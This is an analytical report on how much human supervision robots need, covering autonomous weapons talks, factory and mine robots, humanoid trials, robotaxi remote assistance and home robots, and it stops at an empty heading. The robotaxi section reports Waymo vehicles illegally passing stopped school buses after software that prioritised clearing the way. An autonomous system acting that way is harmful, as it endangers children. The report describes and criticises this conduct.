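International rules might settle what national policies leave vague. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, reached a compromise in Geneva. A group of government experts will spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and will recommend whether to make it legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

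Most of the states that took a side wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at mid-point*, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, puts the number at nearly 100 of the 128 members. The CCW works by consensus, however, so a few states can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding instrument.

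China's past position was more ambiguous. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it supported banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but one of its criteria for "unacceptable" was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. An armed robot with an off switch would escape the ban, even if it was poor at interpreting the people in front of it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee in October, Anews reports. Three days after the Geneva meeting, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond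 the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

The ICRC's proposals address the two reasons for human control separately. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, though better awareness and testing might eventually make weapons predictable enough to avoid this ban. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, however well they perform. Other autonomous weapons, including most missile defences, would face restrictions instead. The experts now have until late 2028 to agree on a text, and any state that objected to a binding treaty this time can object again.

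## Why do factory, warehouse and mine robots need less supervision?

Robots in factories, warehouses and mines need less supervision mainly because people have arranged these sites so that a robot can do its job with very little information about its surroundings. A factory's owner controls almost everything a robot will encounter there, whereas on a battlefield the enemy partly determines what it encounters. About five million robots now work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), and most of them have far less information about their surroundings than a robotaxi does.

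A fenced robot arm has the most orderly surroundings, followed by an arm that shares space with people, a warehouse vehicle and a mine truck. A wrecked nuclear plant has almost no order. If robots need less supervision because their sites are orderly, people should have more to do at less orderly sites.

### Arms behind a fence

A conventional welding arm repeats a stored series of movements. This works because a frame called a fixture holds the parts in the same place every time. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, sheet-metal parts have to sit within 5 millimetres of their intended position on the fixture before the arms weld them, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. When parts are positioned this consistently, an arm does not have to find or recognise them.

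A fence does the same for people. The arm cannot detect anyone, but opening the gate stops the arm. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the part of the ISO 10218 standard on whole robot installations, covers fences, restricted spaces and minimum distances.

The fenced arm has almost no situational awareness, but nobody steers it or answers its questions, because its job requires so little.

If a robot's safety depends on people staying out of its work area, it is dangerous to anyone who enters while its arm can still move. In 1979, a robot at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts.

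### Arms that share space with people

A robot that works without a fence needs a system to detect people, but the system does not have to interpret what they are doing. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before the two can touch. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formula for the necessary distance from a separate technical specification into a binding annex.

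This *protective distance* is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time:

protective distance = person's travel while the robot reacts and stops + robot's travel before braking + robot's travel while braking + allowances

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards her at 1.0 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, during which it travels 0.15 metres. The allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before it is detected add 0.2 metres.

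- person's travel: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres
- robot's travel before braking: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres
- robot's travel while braking: 0.15 metres
- allowances: 0.20 metres

The total is 1.09 metres. The system only has to detect a body and measure how far away it is, because the calculation doesn't depend on who the person is, what she is doing or whether she has noticed the robot.

Because the system can't tell what the person will do, the formula is based on the worst case, in which she keeps walking straight at the robot. If the system knew that she would stand still, 0.45 metres would be enough, which is 0.64 metres less than the formula requires.

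The robot may not detect people itself. In *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, Marvel and Norcross describe external systems, built into the work area, that do the monitoring. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a laser scanner with an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot works at normal speed when both are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they reach the protective field. If the protective field ended at 1.1 metres and the warning field at 2.1, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.6 metres away. The researchers also track where people stand over time and use the results to propose better speeds and distances, which improves the arrangement of the site but not the robot's understanding.

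A robot that assumes the worst gets much less done if people are often nearby. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested a standard controller that assumes a person is approaching at 1.6 metres per second. With their settings, the arm may move towards a person at about 1 metre per second from 1.5 metres away and 0.6 metres per second from 1 metre away, but it must be almost still at half a metre. Over 15,000 simulated seconds (just over four hours), the arm averaged only 15% of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of its route.

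A new controller that also used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap completed 994 laps. Part of this improvement came from the new controller's ability to move the arm out of the person's way, while the standard one had to keep it on its path. The new controller also let the arm stray far from its path, but a second version reduced the average error by 63%.

As with the off-road vehicles that slowed down on uncertain ground, poor awareness cost output but did not create work for an operator.

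Another method, *power and force limiting*, requires even less awareness because the robot may touch people, but only with limited force. The 2025 standard lists pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body, and engineers have to measure the contact forces before the robot starts work. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or a fence to remain the better choice for faster work.

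These rules are hard to apply elsewhere. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the part of the standard for robot manufacturers excludes nuclear facilities, underground work, mobile platforms, military robots and service robots that deal with the public. An arm bolted to the floor can nearly always stop safely, but a robotaxi may have traffic coming up behind it.

### Warehouses with no people in the aisles

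Because warehouse vehicles move around, many warehouses close a whole area to people instead of fencing off each machine. Amazon, which said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, uses many of its robots to carry shelves in such areas. The robots find their position from codes on the floor, and central software plans their routes so that they stay out of each other's way. They bring the shelves to workers at the edge of the area.

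Sometimes a worker has to enter the robots' area, for example to pick up something that has fallen off a shelf. Amazon gives these workers a vest that signals their position to the robots, which slow down and avoid them. The robots therefore don't have to recognise people in camera images.

Picking goods out of a mixed bin is harder to arrange in advance. The robot arm has to find the edges of objects that lie on top of one another, and a shiny bag or two boxes pushed together can cause it to fail. Some companies have the arm send a picture to a remote worker, who marks where to grip. Remote assistance is easier here than on a road, because the arm can wait or try another item without putting anyone in danger.

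One supplier, Plus One Robotics, has claimed that a single remote worker can support up to 50 robots. If each arm makes 600 picks an hour and needs ten seconds of the worker's time for 1% of them, it needs one minute of help per hour, so 50 arms would keep the worker busy for 50 minutes. The claim is plausible if the arms manage at least 99% of picks alone, but at 95% one worker could support at most 12 arms. Consistent with the fan-out formula, the number of robots per worker depends mostly on how often the robots fail.

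### Haul trucks in Western Australia

An open-pit mine is less orderly than a warehouse because its roads move as digging advances, and the surface changes with the weather. But one company controls the site and decides who may drive there. It can give its trucks a digital map of the roads, assign each truck a path, and track the other vehicles.

The world had 3,832 autonomous haul trucks in July 2025, according to GlobalData figures in *WA leads way on autonomous vehicles*, an article from the Australian industry association HVIA. China had 2,090 in August 2025, and Australia had the next largest number. In Western Australia, controllers work both at the mines and in Perth, the trade magazine Fully Loaded reported in 2019. Reliable public figures for trucks per controller are scarce, and they would leave out the field staff who, according to HVIA, watch the vehicles on site and make sure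 that the survey lines guiding them are correct.

At one mine, an autonomous truck collided with a manned water cart during a night shift. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to stop beneath an excavator's bucket, while the water cart was coming the other way. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the intersection existed in the control system, but no signs or markings on the ground showed it to other drivers. The water cart's driver did not know which way the truck was going to turn.

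The truck was following a correct map. It was the person who lacked situational awareness, because they did not project what the truck would do next. A site that is orderly for its machines can still confuse people if that order exists only in software.

Some risks remain even after the people are removed, and someone still has to check that the map matches the pit. In February 2019, two of Fortescue Metals Group's autonomous trucks collided at low speed. According to Fully Loaded, the state's mining regulator responded that system operators had to be competent and that verifying local conditions was critical.

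It is harder to say whether autonomous trucks are safer than trucks with drivers. WorkSafe WA's *Reportable incidents* lists interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians as leading factors in the state's potentially most serious mining incidents, but it groups all vehicles together. A fair comparison would need collision rates per hour or kilometre for each kind of truck. Individual incident reports can show how a collision happened but don't provide these rates.

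### Fukushima, where the order is gone

Nuclear plants are normally among the most carefully documented buildings. The 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi made much of the plant's documentation useless, because melted fuel and wreckage now lie where the drawings show something else. Radiation keeps people out, as a fence does in a factory, but nobody has arranged the interior for a robot.

The plant's owner, TEPCO, began inserting a robotic arm into the containment vessel of the No. 2 reactor on 2 October 2026, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). People operate the arm remotely. It extends to about 22 metres and can explore a much wider area than the simple device TEPCO used before, according to The Japan News' *Fukushima N-Plant Debris Retrieval Robot to Be Deployed* (2026).

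The work is slow. TEPCO expects this investigation alone to take about half a year and hopes to collect several grams of debris next year. Its two earlier attempts removed about 0.9 grams. That is about a billionth of the hazardous material in the plant, of which around 880 tons remain, according to AFP's *Robot arm unveiled for Fukushima debris removal* (2026). Full-scale removal will not start before 2037.

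Limited awareness is one reason to keep people in control here. Another is that a mistake is harder to recover from than a delay. Nobody can walk in and free a 4.6-ton arm if it gets stuck, but an hour spent waiting for an operator's decision matters little in a project that will last decades. Even a much more capable robot might therefore still have an operator.

Part of the current work is also meant to make the surroundings more predictable for later machines. TEPCO plans to use high-pressure water jets to cut away rails and cables that block the arm. It also plans to collect three-dimensional data for designing new equipment.

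### Humanoids on trial

Humanoid robots could in principle work in places that nobody has rearranged for them. Most car plants are halls designed for people, and rebuilding one for conventional automation often costs more than the machine, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. If humanoids worked well in such places with little supervision, that would show that better robots can make an orderly site unnecessary.

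The trials so far are a weak test of this, because most of them put the robot at a single, well-prepared station. According to Centrum.cz, the Figure 02 robot at BMW did one job for 11 months in a space prepared and guarded for it, while the people around it dealt with anything unusual. BMW has since announced that the next model, Figure 03, will do a harder job, sorting parts that arrive in no particular order. The announcement (Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*) includes no performance figures for this job.

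The most closely watched trial took place in June 2026 in Nanchang, China, where the robot maker AGIBOT streamed six days of work on a tablet production line. Its robots took tablets from a conveyor, placed them in testing machines and sorted them. AGIBOT (2026) reports that they completed 64,828 tasks in more than 64 hours with a success rate of 99.99%, but it does not report the number of interventions.

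In at least one case, someone had to step in. Zhang (2026) reports in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* that a robot lost communication with a testing machine and two tablets ended up stacked together. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Better perception might not have prevented this, because the failure was in communication between machines.

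Official accounts of the same trial are more flattering. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports work 24 hours a day and a 100% success rate in telling good tablets from bad. But Zhang gives the hours as 8 am to 7 pm. Six days on that schedule come to 66 hours, which fits AGIBOT's own total, whereas six 24-hour days would come to 144.

Reports on other trials are less detailed. Siemens (2026) tested a wheeled humanoid that moved containers at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen Kuavo robots that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They take 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that robots from the company Aitu separate pieces of fabric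 in Chinese garment factories.

The reported success rates allow a rough estimate of how often something went wrong.

| Robot and task | Reported result | Implied failures per hour | Intervention rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens trial, moving containers | Over 90% success at 60 moves an hour | Up to 6 | Not given | Siemens |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | Over 98% success, 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours | Up to 1.2 | Not given | City News Service |
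| Figure 02 at BMW, loading sheet metal | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, with a target of over 99% | Up to 0.24 if it met the target | Target of zero per shift, result not given | Figure |
| AGIBOT, loading tablets | 99.99% success, 64,828 tasks in 64 hours | About 0.1 | Not given, at least one | AGIBOT and Zhang |
| Aitu, separating fabric | 97% success with one type of product and fabric | Cannot be estimated | Not given | Xinhua, from the company |

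(The Figure estimate counts 30,000 cycles of three parts each, because the target applied to whole cycles.)

The number of failures can differ from the number of interventions, because a robot may pick up a container it dropped by itself, and a person may prevent a failure by straightening a part just in time. In an earlier statement, AGIBOT claimed "minimal human intervention" and less than 4% of time lost. In an 11-hour day, 4% would be about 26 minutes, and the figure does not show who got the robots going again.

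Nearly all these numbers come from companies that make or use the robots, and even the best results are for tasks with few surprises. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed only 56% of their trials in unfamiliar homes. The tasks and robots are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the success in factories comes from the predictability of the station.

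### Has supervision only moved?

There is good evidence for the objection that people supervise these robots as much as ever, but at other times and under other job titles. AGIBOT and its customer had to fix about 60 problems between installing the first robots in December and the end of the trial, including sensor errors that made robots collide. Zhang also quotes the customer's robotics manager, who says engineers still have to train the robots for every new task. The Kuavo robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. By late 2023, BHP had trained more than 2,000 employees in its Queensland coal division in automation and data, according to HVIA.

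Some of this work, such as replacing a worn joint, is not supervision in any useful sense, since a mechanic would do the same for a forklift. But the remote worker who marks where an arm should grip is clearly supervising it, and the surveyor who checks a haul road supplies in advance knowledge that the truck lacks. The objection is right to that extent, because the robots can work alone only when people have already done much of the perceiving and understanding for them.

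These robots still need less human attention, often much less. A teleoperated robot takes an hour of a person's time for every hour it works. The picking arm in the earlier example takes one minute, and a technician shared between 20 such arms would add three more. The timing also differs, since a surveyor can check a road in daylight before the trucks arrive, while a remote driver has to react within a second.

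How much an owner saves depends on how long the arrangement lasts. If engineers spend 40 hours preparing a station that runs unchanged for 4,000 hours, preparation adds 36 seconds to each hour of the robot's work. If the product changes after 80 hours, preparation adds 30 minutes to each hour, and the owner might do better to have a person drive the robot or do the job by hand. City News Service reports that small manufacturers whose lines often change are interested in humanoids for this reason. For now, having to retrain the robots for each new task reduces the benefit.

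## Why do robotaxis, delivery robots and home robots still call on people?

A factory owner can arrange a workstation so that a robot needs little information about its surroundings. Companies that run robots on streets, on pavements and in kitchens can't control those places in the same way. Their robots encounter strangers, roadworks and other people's clutter, so the companies keep people on call.

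The best evidence is about self-driving vehicles. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their vehicles use remote workers. His office published the replies together. The first, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), covers self-driving trucks.

### One request, from trigger to resumption

Motional, a robotaxi developer, described a typical request in its reply. A car reaches a pickup area where the traffic controls are unusual:

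1. The software recognises that the situation is ambiguous and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. The car sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with information about the scene and a plan of its own.
3. An agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get around a blockage.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors detect at that moment. If something is in the way, the car does not go.
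5. If the way is clear, the car drives on. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

Waymo's agents do similar work, but some of their tasks are much simpler, such as checking whether a car is clean or still has someone in it. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. It may also send a request as a precaution when it could confidently proceed without help. The number of requests therefore overstates how often the cars are stuck.

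Waiting for an answer is harmless only if the car has stopped out of the way. In *Are robotaxis finally here?*, Domonoske describes how a Waymo she had ordered in Los Angeles stopped in the middle of an intersection and blocked a construction truck. A worker in a reflective vest shouted and waved at it to move. A human driver would have understood at once, but the car took about four minutes to move aside. She doesn't say whether it had asked anyone for help.

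### Who moves the vehicle?

Waymo, Tesla and Aurora all describe their remote workers as assistants, but Tesla's can do considerably more.

| Company | What a remote worker can normally do | Direct control | If nobody answers or the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | None, apart from an unused tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | The car finds a place to pull over |
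| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and move it a short distance | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Tesla's reply gives no procedure |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |

Tesla's operators can nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination. If everything else has failed, they can take the controls themselves to move a badly placed car without waiting for an employee or the emergency services to reach it. Tesla says they can do this only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the same reply it says direct control starts only from a standstill.

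Waymo's tool is more limited. On a high-speed road, a specially trained agent could prompt a stopped car to creep from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training. As described, the tool is still closer to remote driving than to advice, because the car carries out the movement but the person decides that it should move and in which direction.

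Aurora has gone furthest in ruling out remote control, because nobody has remote access to its trucks' steering, brakes or accelerator. It also requires that a truck stay safe if a request for help goes unanswered for any reason. If Aurora meets this requirement, its remote specialists mainly keep freight moving. The company might keep paying for them long after its trucks could drive safely alone, because a truck stopped beside the freeway can't deliver its freight.

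All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo points to a video in which an agent suggests a path but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way.

### The figure that nobody would give

None of the seven companies would say how often people step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility argued that the figures could mislead because its rate keeps changing and companies measure such rates differently. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said that the raw number of requests reveals little about its cars, because the cars resolve so many of them on their own.

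That objection to counting requests is fair, but it doesn't apply to another figure the senator asked for, the proportion of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that too. It said only that requests per mile had fallen materially.

Motional has released limited data on how its cars' need for remote help has changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. After Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles, that share fell to about 6%. This is what we would expect if the cars call on people because of limited situational awareness, since they should need less help with a type of situation once they can handle it themselves.

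However, the share doesn't show how much the total number of requests fell, if at all. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests a day in 2022, 90 about obstacles and ten about other things. If the ten others stayed constant, the total would now be about 11 a day. If the total stayed at 100, requests about other things would have risen from ten to 94. Obstacles would account for 6% of requests in both cases, but the cars would need much less help only in the first.

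Markey has asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave a Waymo robotaxi in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus. The case is the best public test of the claim that a car can refuse bad advice.

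According to the NTSB, the morning was clear and dry, and it was already light. After the robotaxi stopped, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. A fourth passed while the robotaxi was waiting for the agent's answer. Then the agent replied, the robotaxi set off, and the car behind it followed.

| Party | What it had to go on | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi | Enough to stop and to suspect a school bus | Asked, then accepted the wrong answer |
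| The agent in Michigan | The question and whatever the car sent | Answered "No" while the stop arms were out |
| The drivers of five other cars | A direct view in daylight | Passed the bus |
| The bus and its driver | Certain knowledge that children were boarding | Showed flashing lights and two stop arms |

The preliminary findings don't describe what the agent saw or how long the agent looked. A foreign driving licence is an unlikely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US licence because Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local one. The five other drivers' behaviour doesn't show how hard the scene was to read either, because some may have misunderstood the signals and others may have understood them and gone anyway.

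The car could refuse advice, but that helped little here because it had asked a factual question it could not answer itself. It can check a suggested path more easily, since its sensors can detect whether anything is in the way.

The wording of the question made this worse. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. If the car had sent them separately, it might have had enough evidence on one to detect that something was wrong. Waymo could also require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 times, but the actual benefit would be smaller because they would be looking at the same images.

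A bus could also broadcast a signal while its stop arms are out, as the vests in Amazon's warehouses signal a worker's position to the robots. The car would then not have to interpret the bus's lights, but every school district would have to fit its buses with the equipment.

### An earlier fault with the same result

Waymo's cars had passed Austin's school buses before, for a different reason. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then set off too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then moved off because their software calculated that they were blocking the bus.

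These cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, so their mistake was mainly in projection. Waymo mentions no requests for help from them in its account, whereas the car in January was uncertain enough to send one.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that they no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped. However, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passings by late January, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). Waymo met the district in December to review data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that the vehicles still had difficulty recognising the signals (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

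The school districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. This would have narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they may work, and prevented most encounters with school buses. Waymo refused in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The company said its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week and were safer around them than human drivers.

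The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether the earlier fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

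The early figures from Austin don't fit NHTSA's description. In a letter published by NHTSA, the school district counted 19 passings, only five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that new software was in place. The count had reached 23 by late January, but most of those passings still happened before the fix. NHTSA is therefore probably counting later incidents, other cities or both.

Nobody has yet established how many of the passings involved a remote agent. CBS News expected the NTSB's investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January, while Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that it could take up to 24. The January case shows that an agent's wrong answer can override a car's caution, but not how often this happens.

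### Calling 911

Remote workers would still have some tasks even if the cars understood every scene. For example, a specialised Waymo team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to passengers and police, and arranges towing.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports that the car braked from 17 mph before the impact and stopped in its lane almost immediately afterwards. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The child had minor injuries.

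The agent's work began only after the collision. A machine could place the call, but a person still has to answer the dispatcher's questions and deal with the police. The order of events differs from the Cruise crash of 2023, in which the car began to pull over before anyone had checked where the injured pedestrian was. But Waymo told Markey that it designs its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not a person confirms it, so a car that misjudged what it had hit could repeat Cruise's mistake.

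### Delivery robots at the kerb

Delivery robots carry meals and parcels along pavements at roughly walking pace. Zhou and colleagues describe how operators supervise robots like these, either by watching the camera feeds continuously or by waiting for alerts.

The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that Kiwibot's early delivery service in Berkeley, California, relied on workers in Colombia who sent the robots new waypoints every five to ten seconds. Each worker could handle up to three robots and earned less than $2 an hour, so a worker handling three cost the company under 70 cents per robot per hour. At that price, better sensors and software might not have been worth buying. A company can therefore keep using human supervisors because their labour is cheap, even if engineers know how to make the robots more aware.

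Starship Technologies, which runs large fleets on university campuses, says its robots drive themselves 99% of the time. Even if that is right, the remaining 1% could matter a good deal, because 1% of a half-hour trip is 18 seconds, long enough to cross two roads.

Crossing a road requires far more awareness than following a pavement. At 1.5 metres per second, a delivery robot takes 8 seconds to cross a 12-metre-wide road, and a car at 30 mph travels 107 metres in that time. The robot has to detect cars more than 100 metres away and predict whether they will slow down, often from a low position behind parked vehicles. On the pavement, it can stop within a step or two of anything it detects, so a few metres of reliable perception may be enough.

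Handing over to a person at a crossing helps only if the person judges it well. In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot stopped at police tape at a suspected crime scene in Hollywood. Bystanders lifted the tape, and a remote operator decided to send the robot through. The company's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told TechCrunch that the robot would never have crossed by itself. As in Austin, stopping was the right choice and a person overrode it. The operator may have understood the bystanders' gesture, but was wrong to treat them as having the authority to let the robot through.

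Cities have also required supervision for their own reasons. In 2017, San Francisco limited companies to testing three delivery robots each and required a person to stay within 30 feet of every robot. The city's concern was largely about who may use crowded pavements, and better robot perception would not have resolved it.

A stationary robot can also be a hazard. Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, described in CityLab in 2019 how a Starship robot that was waiting to cross stopped on a kerb ramp while she was crossing a busy street. She could not get off the road before the traffic lights changed. The university paused the robots' trial. The robot may have correctly assessed the risk to itself, since it was safe at the kerb, but it apparently did not recognise what the ramp was for or that someone else might need it.

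Passers-by do some of the work that operators would otherwise have to do. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, studied video recordings of delivery robots and found that people in the street let them through, for instance by making room. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022) studied robots stuck in snow in Tallinn, where passers-by helped to free them. Company figures for autonomy may count such trips as successful because no employee stepped in, which would overstate how capable the robots are.

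### The person behind the home robot

When a home robot can't do a chore, a stranger may do it by operating the robot remotely. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid that costs $20,000. The company said NEO could open doors, fetch things and switch off lights by itself. For a chore it did not know, the owner could book a 1X employee to operate it remotely.

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot before that announcement. She did not see it do anything autonomously, though 1X gave her a video of it opening a door by itself. An employee wearing a virtual reality headset teleoperated the robot through every chore she watched. Fetching a bottle of water from a nearby fridge took about a minute, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five.

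Stern's test is more than a year old, and 1X has had time to improve the software. But the 56% success rate that Salvador reported for Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes suggests that home robots in general are still far from reliable.

The times in Stern's test also show that a robot can be slow even when a person controls it. The operator knew what a dishwasher was and where the plates should go, but the robot's hands and the operator's limited sense of depth and touch slowed the work. More awareness in the robot's software would not necessarily improve either.

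### Supervision that produces training data

A teleoperated chore also gives the company a recording that pairs the robot's camera images with the movements the operator made in response. Engineers can train a model on these recordings to reproduce the movements when it receives similar images, a method called *imitation learning*.

For *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), Fu, Zhao and Finn used about 50 demonstrations of each household task, such as rinsing a pan or putting away a pot, along with data from an earlier robot. Collecting that many is manageable in one kitchen, but a model trained there can fail in another where the cupboards are elsewhere. For its π0.5 model, Physical Intelligence collected about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes and other settings, and found that performance in new homes improved as it added more training locations.

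A company with robots in customers' homes could collect this variety much faster. If 10,000 owners each booked one ten-minute session a week, they would produce about 1,700 hours of recordings a week, more than four times what Physical Intelligence collected. The company would therefore have a reason to connect people to its robots even when a robot could have finished the task clumsily on its own, which would make the amount of teleoperation in homes a poor measure of how aware the robots are.

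Robotaxi companies also learn from human assistance, but on a smaller scale. Motional told Senator Ed Markey that plans its agents have reviewed can become training data, which it hopes will reduce the need for assistance. A home robot's operator has to see inside the home, whereas a robotaxi mostly records public streets, and Motional's agents cannot use the cameras inside the car.

1X said that owners would approve each session, could put rooms out of bounds and could have the software blur people in the video. These measures help protect privacy, but blurring can also hide details an operator needs to work safely, such as a toddler reaching for the dishwasher door.

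Recordings from home robots can also reach people the owners didn't expect to see them. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that contract workers who labelled training images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners had shared intimate ones on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. The people in those homes had agreed to data collection, though some felt misled about how the company would use the data. A humanoid could record more of a home than a vacuum cleaner does, because its cameras are at about head height instead of floor level and its operator may have to open the cupboards.

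### Speed, harm and stopping

Robotaxis, delivery robots and home robots need people for different reasons, in large part because they differ in how much damage they can do before anyone can react.

| Robot | Usual speed | Possible harm | What stopping involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | Up to 30 mph or more on city streets | Death or serious injury | Traffic behind it may hit it, and it may block the road |
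| Delivery robot | About 4 mph | Falls and bruises, or worse if it makes someone swerve or traps them in the road | Usually simple on a pavement, but dangerous on a crossing or a kerb ramp |
| Home humanoid | Walking pace | Falls, trapped fingers, burns or breakages | Easy while it stands still and balanced, harder in mid-step or with something hot in its hands |

A 2,200-kilogram car travelling at 30 mph has about 3,500 times the kinetic energy of a 35-kilogram delivery robot at 4 mph. The car's software therefore has to handle every emergency itself, and a human operator can help only with less urgent questions. A delivery robot can hand over more of the driving because it can usually stop and wait for the operator.

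Cutting the power safely stops a wheeled robot on level ground, but it may make a two-legged robot fall over. If a 30-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass dropped 90 centimetres, the fall would release about 265 joules, more than four times the energy of the delivery robot at full speed. Such a fall matters most around small children and frail people. 1X reduced the danger by making NEO light and soft, and its chief executive told Stern that the robot would not handle anything hot, heavy or sharp.

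When a home robot can't make sense of its surroundings, it can usually stop safely, so it needs a remote person for safety less than a robotaxi does. It still needs one to finish chores such as the dishes, because few people would pay $20,000 for a robot that stopped at every unfamiliar cupboard.

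## Under what conditions can supervision be relaxed?

A home robot that stops in front of an unfamiliar cupboard does no harm, so its owner can leave it alone long before it is any good at chores. A robotaxi company has to show much more before it takes the driver out of a car. In general, an owner can reasonably relax supervision to the extent that six conditions hold:

1. The robot works only in a bounded operational design domain.
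2. It can stop safely wherever it works.
3. It detects most of the situations it cannot handle.
4. Its mistakes do little harm, or someone can undo them.
5. There is enough evidence that it performs well.
6. Someone is answerable when it fails.

A robot without a supervisor does not necessarily meet these conditions, since jamming may simply have cut it off.

### Testing the conditions on real robots

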